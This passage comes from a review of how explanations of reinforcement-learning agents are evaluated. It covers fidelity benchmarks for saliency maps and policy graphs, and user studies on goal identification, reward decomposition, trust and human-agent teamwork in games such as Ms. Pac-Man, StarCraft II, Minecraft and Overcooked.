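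The robot may also fall because it has never seen a blurred ramp, rather than because it normally relies on a clear view of one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this kind of input shift as a key limitation of tests that alter features. One remedy is to train a new model from scratch on data without those features. The review notes that this measures how informative the chosen features are on average, but does not directly check the explanation of a particular decision. Retraining is especially problematic for agents, because a new agent may learn a different strategy and encounter different states.

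### Results that depend on the disturbance

Huber and colleagues tested five saliency methods on agents for four Atari games. They first replaced the agents' learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. If a map reflects what the agent has learned, this should change it a lot. Maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when they randomised the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. When they altered the formula to count only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to that layer, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

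In the other test, a removal test in reverse, Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame, then uncovered the pixels in order of importance according to each map and measured how quickly the agent's original preference returned. They tried both making the hidden pixels black and giving them random colours. They repeated this for 1,000 states in each game and included random maps for comparison.

No method did well in every test. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, SARFA scored 1.70 for recovering the agent's preference for its chosen action when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When the hidden pixels had random colours, SARFA scored −0.74, lower than the random maps' −0.22. SARFA had made these maps using black patches. When Huber and colleagues switched it to blurring, its score with random colours rose to 1.12, but its score with black pixels fell to about the level of the random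 maps. Such a map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of disturbance, which may not be the type that matters to the reader.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *XRL-Bench*, provide a standard set of tests for methods that rate the importance of features. It has five measures:

| Measure | What researchers do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the important features to zero and count how often the action stays the same | Low |
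| AUM | Set the unimportant features to zero and count how often the action stays the same | High |
| PGI | Add slight noise to the important features and measure the change in the network's output | High |
| PGU | Add slight noise to the unimportant features and measure the change in the network's output | Low |
| RIS | Change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes | Low |

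The first four metrics measure fidelity, each averaged over different numbers of altered features. The last measures stability. None measures return, so an explanation could score well by identifying the road sign at the junction described by Beechey and colleagues.

Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods in four environments where the state is a list of numbers. Their own method, TabularSHAP, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent, then calculates Shapley values for the trees. It had the best result in 7 of the 8 comparisons that set features to zero, but in only 1 of the 8 that used noise.

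The two kinds of test gave contradictory results in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. TabularSHAP was the best of the seven methods when features were set to zero. When the test used noise instead, the features it rated unimportant affected the output more (0.522) than those it rated important (0.452). One possible reason is that zero is a meaningful value in this game. An agent that receives an angle of zero gets false information that the pole is upright, rather than no information about the angle.

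Methods that explain an agent by altering its input, including SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues, generally did poorly. In the Atari game *Breakout*, setting to zero the pixels that SARFA rated important left an average of 25% of actions unchanged, compared with 27% for the pixels it rated unimportant. For DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by working backwards through the network, the figures were 16% and 63%. DeepSHAP was also among the most stable methods, though a stable explanation can still be wrong.

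These rankings need some caution because Xiong and colleagues were testing their own method against others, and they calculated every score under two definitions of importance and kept the better result. Their benchmark still shows that a single fidelity score is not enough to choose a method.

### Building a second agent from the explanation

A more demanding test is to let the explanation control an agent. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) did this for Cart Pole in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*. A policy graph describes states in simple terms, such as "pole falling left" or "cart moving right", and records how often the agent takes each action in each described state. It can therefore be used to predict what the agent will do in a given state. Climent and colleagues built a second agent that,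 at every step, takes the action the graph gives for the current state.

The first version often let the pole fall or the cart leave the track. None of its ten descriptions covered a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving, a situation the original agent had learned to handle. Climent and colleagues added two descriptions for it, and the second agent became effective. The test exposed a gap that people might not notice from reading the graph's answers, because the answers sounded sensible.

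They then trained 105 agents for different lengths of time and built a graph for each one. The original agents kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of runs, and the graph-based agents did so in 78.16%. Agents that chose at random between the original policy and the graph at each step succeeded in 72.95% of runs. Agents that chose between the original policy and a random action succeeded in only 5.54% of runs.

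The two agents behaved differently despite their nearly identical success rates. Across individual runs, the correlation between their movements was only 0.26 for the cart, though it was 0.55 for the pole. At some stages of training, the graph-based agents also succeeded in more than 80% of runs while the originals stayed below 80%. A graph that outperforms its agent is an inaccurate explanation because it leaves out some of the agent's mistakes. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graphs describe the general strategy but may not explain every individual case.

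*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) extends the method to explain what an agent is trying to do. It measures how often the agent goes on to fulfil an intention attributed to it, and how much of the time the graph can attribute one. Designers may have to trade off the two measures, because a graph that attributes intentions only in clear cases will be right more often but will explain less.

### Testing the claims that researchers draw from maps

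Fidelity tests check the saliency map, but researchers usually want to learn about the agent's strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers draw conclusions about behaviour from these maps. Among 90 papers that cited saliency methods, they found 11 that used the maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour. Of the 46 claims in those papers, 40 (87%) included a proposed explanation of the behaviour, but only 3 (7%) came with an additional experiment.

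One of those three experiments tested the claim that an agent had memorised its route through *Ms. Pac-Man*. Researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it, as expected if the claim were true. Other claims would be hard to test. For example, Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

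Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims based on saliency maps state which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as it should if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way, using three types of saliency map. They trained an agent for each of two Atari games, using versions that let them move objects and edit the score.

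The first claim came from *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency depended heavily on location, so the map did not support a general claim about tunnels.

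The second claim concerned *Amidar*, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent might use the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, yet the score's saliency varied over time in almost the same way in every case. For one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps therefore revealed little about which changes to the score would harm the agent's performance.

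The third claim was that enemies in *Amidar* became more salient as they approached, because the agent had learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method showed a weak pattern of this kind, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so most of the original pattern probably came from something else that varied during play. The other types of map gave no better support for the claim.

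Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour and cannot explain it alone. Their experiments don't show that the maps were inaccurate. In *Breakout*, the agent may have responded to bricks in one part of the screen, as the map showed, while people supplied the idea of a tunnel. In *Amidar*, changing the score reduced the agent's rewards, so the score did matter, but the map couldn't show how the agent used it. The experiments show that plausible claims based on saliency maps can fail when tested, but they covered only two games and used newly trained agents, so they don't settle whether the original claims were true of the agents in earlier papers.

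### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept all this and reply that the maps are still a good source of ideas to test. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the best support for this reply. They added up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of frames, compared agents trained in different ways, and then tested whether the differences affected behaviour.

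Beylier and colleagues trained ten *Breakout* agents with each of four algorithms. The bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with DQN or a related algorithm, and about 20% for agents trained with PPO or A2C. This suggested that the first group would be more vulnerable to a change in the bricks' appearance. When the bricks' colour was changed, the first group's scores fell almost to zero at times during training, while the second group's hardly changed. Altering the score display or the colour of the wall, which were not salient, had no measurable effect on either group. Three other saliency methods also showed the first group's reliance on the bricks.

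Another experiment used a version of *Pong* with a second ball that earned no reward. The maps indicated that agents still responded to this ball, and in controlled trials they sometimes played it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. An engineer could use such a result to find behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage.

Their third case is weaker. Simulated arms that learned to press buttons in fixed positions relied mainly on sensing where their joints were. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised the button positions, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. The buttons were more salient for the new agents, which is consistent with memorisation by the original ones. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they missed.

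The reply is therefore correct, provided that someone runs the tests. It is less clear that saliency maps are better than other sources of hypotheses. An engineer might have found the weakness in *Breakout* without a map, by changing the colour of each object in turn. Neither Atrey and colleagues nor Beylier and colleagues compared how often ideas from maps succeeded with how often ideas from watching the agent did. Such a comparison would show whether the maps save any work.

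### Checking explanations against a known mechanism

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the true reasons for a trained network's decisions. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that researchers need a system that is complicated but completely understood. They cite an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the type of processor used in the Atari console. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

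Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the whole console in software so that modern explanation methods can work on it. Their versions reproduce the memory and screen of the original emulator exactly in all 64 games they support. A researcher can now use a method to identify which part of the machine produced a certain pixel, then check the answer. So far they have shown that this is feasible but have not compared explanation methods. The known mechanism is also the console's, not that of an agent playing on it. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust, but one that succeeded might still fail on a trained network. Until researchers have a similar test for agents, the closest substitute is to plant a known answer during training, as Greydanus and colleagues did when they taught agents to cheat.

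Understanding, validating and refining a policy all require fidelity. If the delivery robot's explanation is wrong, people will mispredict its route, the building manager will approve it based on behaviour it doesn't have, and the engineer may try to repair a fault that isn't there. But a faithful explanation can still be useless to people. An exact copy of the robot's network would have a fidelity of 100%, because it would choose the same action in every state, but it would be just as unreadable as the original. In *XRL-Bench*, one of the games is an online basketball game whose state has 520 features. A method could correctly rate the importance of all 520 for every decision, and a player or developer might still be unable to predict what the agent would do next.

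## Experiments on whether explanations help people understand an agent

Researchers test whether explanations help people understand an agent by giving them different explanations of the same agent and comparing their answers to questions about it. They ask people to predict the agent's actions, describe how it makes decisions or identify its goal. Most of the experiments use simple games, and the results depend heavily on the type of explanation and the question asked.

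### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, and these parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For the delivery robot, the parts for delivery, steps and falls are 10, −3 and −1 on the short route, and 10, −5 and 0 on the long one. An explanation can show each part as a bar, so people can compare the routes part by part.

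Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They built a game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them each turn. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. One group saw only the game and the score. The others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

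All participants went through the same 14 decisions by the agent. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with their group's explanation. The explanation could therefore help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded these descriptions against four basic facts about the agent, such as that it tries to maximise its score.

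People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference). People who saw only one explanation did not do significantly better than those who saw neither. Anderson and colleagues also pooled everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, and found that they did better than the rest (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086). The grading may have favoured people who saw reward bars, because the bars display the agent's predicted scores. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars.

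The predictions followed a different pattern. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate group and people with neither were the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. A participant without explanations guessed this from the enemies' health, while one with both explanations tried to combine several factors and chose wrongly. Reward bars helped at other decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, even if a tank threatened a friendly city, and people who had seen reward bars predicted this more accurately. No group showed signs of improving over the session.

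The agent also had a fault for people to find. It expected large penalties for damaging its friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. The cause was its training algorithm, SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next:

Q꜀(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q꜀(s, a) + α [r꜀ + γ Q꜀(s′, a′)]

Here c is one type of reward, and a′ is the next action. During training, a′ was sometimes a random attack on a friend, because the agent was exploring. The penalties for those attacks remained in its estimates after the attacks stopped. Similarly, a delivery robot that sometimes swerved at random on the ramp during training could overestimate the risk of a fall.

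The reward bars displayed these mistaken estimates accurately, but people had to notice that they were mistaken. Only eight participants showed that they understood the problem. All eight had seen reward bars, but about 50 others who had also seen them did not report the problem. People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps.

### Policy summaries

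Another way to explain a policy is to show clips of the agent at work. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm for choosing the clips, looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum cover all the actions available in state s. As the agent plays, HIGHLIGHTS keeps the most important states it has found so far, along with the moments around each one. To keep the summary from filling with near-identical scenes, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

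At the delivery robot's fork, the Q-values are 6 and 5, so the importance is only 1. Suppose that on the ramp, going straight is worth 7 and steering over the edge, which always causes a fall, is worth −12, so the importance is 19. A short summary would show the robot steering safely up the ramp but could leave out the fork where it chose the ramp. This would help someone check that the robot can steer, but not someone who wanted to know how much risk it accepts.

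*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original user study of HIGHLIGHTS, in which people watched summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries judged the agents' relative skill better than people who watched clips chosen in other ways. But a person can tell that one agent is better than another without knowing what either can and cannot do, so *Interestingness Elements* recommends testing whether people understand an agent's capabilities and limitations.

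In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked participants to compare the performance of Pac-Man agents and to analyse the strategy of individual agents. Some participants watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others watched clips of situations the agent was likely to encounter in ordinary play. Two of the four groups also saw saliency maps on the clips.

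People who watched the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although some evidence suggested that the maps helped people work out what information the agent used. In an earlier Pac-Man experiment, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the agent's behaviour equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. In these games, people seem to have gained more from seeing well-chosen moments of play than from seeing which pixels mattered to the agent.

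Policy summaries can also include reward bars, but the combination is hard to test fairly. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants who saw both received still images of the important states instead of videos, because reward bars take time to read. The bars gave them information about the agent's preferences, but the images did not show what happened before and after each decision. Comparing these participants with the video groups therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

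### Causal explanations

A causal explanation traces an action through a graph of its effects. For the delivery robot, one chain might link the short route to fewer steps and then to a smaller penalty, while another might link it to crossing the ramp and then to a possible fall. The system could use the first chain to explain why the robot took the short route, and the second to explain why it didn't take that route on an icy day.

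Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, developed explanations of this kind for agents playing StarCraft II. The game suits the method because an action such as constructing a building may help only much later, through the soldiers the building produces. The researchers divided 120 people evenly between different types of explanation. Participants watched the agent play, read the explanations, and then predicted what the agent would do next in new situations. They also rated how satisfying the explanations were.

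Some participants read causal explanations, while others read simpler statements, such as that an action was likely to increase a certain quantity. Anderson and colleagues, reviewing the study, report that the causal explanations did significantly better than the alternatives. They also note that participants chose from a list of only some of the agent's possible actions. In four of the prediction tasks, participants had already seen the causal chain that led to the correct answer, but with different numbers. Success on those tasks shows that people can apply what they have read, but is weaker evidence that they could predict unfamiliar behaviour.

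A more basic difficulty is that human experts have to decide which causes and outcomes the graph connects. The system learns only how strongly each cause affects each outcome. The explanations might therefore improve people's predictions by teaching them how StarCraft II works, which would help them predict any competent player, rather than by teaching them about this agent. Testing people on a badly trained agent would help separate the two possibilities, because people who knew only the game would expect the agent to play better than it did.

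In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) remove the need for experts to draw the graph. Their system infers the connections from recordings of play, although experts still choose the variables, such as the number of soldiers of each type. They describe the result as a model of the policy's behaviour, not of the agent's internal reasoning. In a small version of a strategy game called MicroRTS, the model predicted the agent's actions with 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for a decision tree.

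They then tested the graphs on eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. The players answered 8 of 8 prediction questions correctly with a causal graph, compared with 4 of 8 without one. Even if all 16 answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The players also had different information in the two conditions. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see Shapley values for the features, but with it they could not look back.

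One sample question asked which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers. The graph's arrows show this kind of influence, so a player might find the answer by reading the graph without learning much about the agent. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not design it for statistical comparisons.

The graphs were also harder to interpret than the scores suggest. One player saw arrows showing that heavy and ranged soldiers each reduced the number of the other, and thought the arrows were contradictory. After the experimenter explained them, the player accepted that the agent was trading one type of soldier for the other. But when Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter statistical threshold to a graph of the agent's overall strategy, both arrows between these types disappeared. The player may have accepted a plausible explanation of a relationship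 that had fairly weak evidence.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Because an action may pay off only much later, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people identify what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
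- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while a pill's effect lasts.
- Survive: half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive.

One of the goals was deliberately irrational, as in the goal test that Gyevnar and Towers proposed. The researchers chose the rewards, so they knew the right answer in every case.

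The study used 100 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision at that moment. The participant chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

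| Method | What participants received | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video from training that starts in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
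| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the training videos produced accuracy above chance for all four goals. With them, 44 of the 100 participants identified at least three of the four goals. With each of the other methods, fewer than ten did, and random guessing would have produced about five.

The two methods that describe the future probably did better because a single action can serve several goals. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left, she may be heading for a row of dots, fleeing a ghost or approaching an energy pill. Neither a sentence saying that she will turn left nor a saliency map highlighting the corridor shows which. A video that continues until she swallows the pill and chases the ghosts makes the pill a much more likely goal than the others.

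Even with the videos, people sometimes confused agents whose different goals led to similar behaviour. They correctly identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one hunting pills and ghosts more often than they identified it correctly. An agent collecting dots will eat pills that lie along its route, so short clips of the two agents can easily look alike.

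The forecasts of future reward helped mainly with one goal. Participants identified the goal of losing a life in 50.5% of cases, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign. To tell the others apart, they had to compare the size and frequency of the expected rewards with each goal's rules. For example, a steady series of half points would indicate survival. The forecasts contained this information, but most participants apparently failed to use it.

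People's expectations also influenced the results. When they saw only a sentence about the next action, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 cases, perhaps because these are normal ways to play. This helps explain why they identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time but were close to chance on the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Participants may have seen a highlighted dot and assumed the agent's goal was to eat it, when the network was using it for something else.

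These results show that an engineer who used such a saliency map to infer the agent's goal would probably be wrong. The maps may still have been accurate, because SARFA explains the agent's next action, and a map could describe that choice correctly and still be compatible with several goals.

It is less certain that the videos succeeded because they described the future. The four methods also differed in format, and only one used video. Towers and colleagues did not include a group that only watched the agent play for the same length of time. Such a group might have done just as well, in which case the method's search for similar situations in the training data would add little. The clips could also mislead people if they came from early in training, before the agent had settled on its final behaviour.

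*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) takes the idea of describing the future further by simulating what would happen after each of the agent's likely actions and arranging the results in a tree. For an agent controlling traffic lights at a simulated junction, the system sampled 100 actions from the agent's policy at each point in the tree and looked three decisions ahead, or about 15 seconds. It then compared the agent's most likely course with the next most likely and advised a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

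In one test, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane beyond the agent's sensor range, so the traffic looked normal to the agent. The system recommended intervening because another signal phase led to better results in the simulation. Feature importances for the agent's current decision did not show any need to intervene. Gozlan and Goldman plan to test the system on people but have not yet done so. An operator using it would have an easier task than the participants in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, because the system turns its forecasts into a recommendation. An experiment would need to check whether operators can recognise bad recommendations.

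### The gap between rated and measured understanding

Towers and colleagues also asked participants how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The ratings did not correlate with accuracy. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the training video (3.50 against 3.56), although their accuracy with the video was 24 percentage points higher. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest rating, even though these produced the second-highest accuracy. Several people may have liked a short, clear sentence without noticing how little information it gave about the goal.

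Participants' confidence was also often misleading. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and only 23.9% of those answers were correct. When they were given the sentence about the next action, only 20.8% of their very confident answers were correct. An engineer who was wrongly confident would have no reason to keep investigating, and so would be in more danger than one who knew that the explanation had not helped.

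The training videos were a partial exception. Accuracy rose from 31.2% when participants felt unconfident to 60.3% when they felt very confident, so people may be able to judge their own understanding when an explanation contains the information they need. The most effective method also received the highest ratings, so the ratings had some value. But a researcher who relied on them would have thought the sentence was nearly as good and rejected the reward forecasts first.

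According to Towers and colleagues, two earlier experiments with agents trained on different rewards also found that people performed poorly despite high confidence. One was the study that combined policy summaries with reward bars. The other used altered game images to show what would have made an agent choose differently. The mismatch is therefore probably not limited to one set of explanations, though all three experiments asked people about agents' goals or preferences.

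This makes high ratings in other studies hard to interpret. The eight players who tested CausalXRL gave its graphs of individual situations an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent and 4.75 for being consistent with the agent's strategy. They spoke to the researchers throughout the session, which may have encouraged generous answers. Their comments are still useful for improving the design. For example, players wanted the graph of the overall strategy to show whether each influence was positive or negative.

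The human study in *ReShap* included a limited test with right answers. Fifty people saw states from *Ms. Pac-Man* and a decision tree that imitated the agent, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. They answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree. The tree's features were numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, with names such as "feature 13" and no known meaning. People could follow every branch correctly by comparing numbers, without learning whether the agent was avoiding a ghost or chasing one.

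The questions in *ReShap* also seem inconsistent with its published tree. The tree starts by checking feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. A better test would be to show people the tree, take it away, and then ask them to predict the agent's actions from the game screen.

### What a correct prediction shows

Prediction is a more objective measure than a rating, but people can predict an action for the wrong reason. In Anderson and colleagues' game, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly at four decisions, two of which offered only one enemy to attack. We can learn little about an explanation from questions that most people answer correctly without it. At two other decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. An average over all the questions can therefore hide the situations in which explanations help or do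 harm.

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong also treats small and large mistakes alike. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) supplemented the usual score with regret, the difference in total reward between the robot's best path and the path a person predicts. If someone predicts that the delivery robot will take the long route at the original fork, the regret is 6 − 5 = 1. If they predict that it will drive over the edge of the ramp, which is a more serious misunderstanding, the regret is much larger.

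Narayan tested whether correcting mistakes helps people learn a policy, as it helps some school pupils learn mathematics. The 39 participants watched two simulated robots move around small grids, then practised predicting their paths. One group only made predictions, another also explained its reasoning, and the third corrected a wrong path before explaining the right one. Thirty participants returned for a second test 1 to 1.5 days later.

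The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations improved slightly and the other group got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence is too weak to support Narayan's suggestion that the techniques improve memory of the policy, but with only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. People who reasoned about the robots' rewards and costs generally made the best predictions, though Narayan acknowledges that they may have been better at the task to begin with.

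Researchers can learn more by asking people to justify their predictions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the StarCraft II experiment, had 30 participants make predictions mainly to get them to think about the agent before explaining its behaviour in their own words. Researchers can also ask about failures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a randomised trial, asked 70 participants to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had caused an unexpected or undesirable action. This is closer to what an engineer does when checking a robot, although knowing what caused a failure is different from knowing how to prevent it.

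Most participants in these experiments were not engineers. Towers and colleagues' online participants took a median of 14 minutes to read the instructions, learn four types of explanation and answer all the questions. Some later said they found the instructions or explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Inattention would tend to push every method's score towards 25%, so it may have made the weaker methods look worse than they are. It cannot easily explain why the videos did so much better, because the same people used all four methods.

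Experts in reinforcement learning might get more out of the same explanations, and would probably find a chart of expected rewards easier to read. But in Towers and colleagues' sample, personal characteristics including knowledge of AI and of *Ms. Pac-Man* accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. Anderson and colleagues' participants had a 20-minute tutorial and up to two hours in a laboratory, and still found reward bars demanding. More time and training might help, but these experiments give little reason to assume they would be enough.

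Anderson and colleagues built a simple game for their experiment because StarCraft II players have around 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching the same match may notice different events. Limiting the agent to four choices made the answers comparable, but also made the agent unusually easy to follow. In a more complicated setting, people might need explanations more, because they could no longer guess the agent's choice from the enemies' health. They would also have more to read, and too much information was already a problem with four choices.

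## Experiments on teamwork and trust, and reports from working systems

People who work with an agent have to make decisions while it acts, often with little time to study an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers divide such work into oversight, in which people watch or instruct the agent; support, in which the agent helps people with their task; and cooperation, in which both work on the task together. An explanation that helps people answer quiz questions about an agent may still distract them when they work with it. It may also make them trust an agent they should overrule.

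### More trust and well-placed trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They measure reliance by recording what people do, for example whether they follow the agent's advice or let it take over a task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Trust is well placed when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

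Suppose a supervisor can approve or overrule the delivery robot's choice of route at 100 forks. The robot is right at 80 of them and wrong at 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices approved | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong choices approved | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Correct decisions by the supervisor | 70 | 78 |

With explanations, the supervisor relies on the robot more and makes more correct decisions. But the supervisor is worse at telling good choices from bad ones, as shown by the gap between the approval rates for good and bad choices, which shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5. Approving every choice without looking would have produced 80 correct decisions. If a wrong route can end in a fall, the harm from the 8 extra wrong approvals may also outweigh the benefit of the 16 extra correct ones.

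*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how likely people are to follow an AI's advice from how well they can tell when they should. An explanation that only made the supervisor more willing to approve would affect only the first.

There is some evidence that explanations can have this effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the model was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The experiment was about a model's predictions, so its results may not apply to people watching an agent act over time.

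### Building a house with a robot

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested both understanding and teamwork in the game Minecraft. A simulated robot collected materials and made some of the parts for a house, while a human player did all the building. Two small decision trees controlled the robot. One inferred what the player was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The researchers designed the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot study to make the robot cooperative. The explanations therefore matched the robot's policy exactly, but the robot had not learned that policy.

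They compared three displays: one with no explanation, one with a short phrase stating the trees' current output (a status explanation), and one showing the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered questions every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their answers to questions about what it would do next.

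In the second experiment, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house with the robot. They believed they were working with three different robots, although only the explanations changed. The researchers noticed that the times people took to build the house alone fell into two clusters, and called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished significantly faster with status explanations than with the trees or no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations, and those who saw both of the robot's trees were slower than those who saw only the one that chose its actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected a cooperative robot to behave as it did, so the explanations distracted them and added little. The longer delay with two trees supports this, but the groups were small and the researchers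 formed them only after seeing the building times.

People still rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so the explanations seem to have improved experts' opinion of the robot while slowing them down. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the trees, which were not the best option for either group.

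### An agent that announces its plans

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested status explanations with a learned policy. In *Overcooked-AI*, a player and an agent share a small kitchen and earn points by cooking and serving onion soup. At every time step, the agent's higher-level "manager" policy selects one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving the soup, and its lower-level "worker" policy chooses the individual movements.

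The explanations reported the manager's own selection, so they needed no surrogate that might misrepresent the agent. In a pilot with eight students, reporting every selection was overwhelming because the selections changed so often. The final system therefore gave explanations only at certain moments, such as when the player was in the agent's way, and at most once every six seconds.

Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 saw them as text at the bottom of the screen and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice. Each person played four games of 80 seconds. The average score was 125 without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). The study could reliably detect only large effects, so explanations may still have had a smaller effect in either direction.

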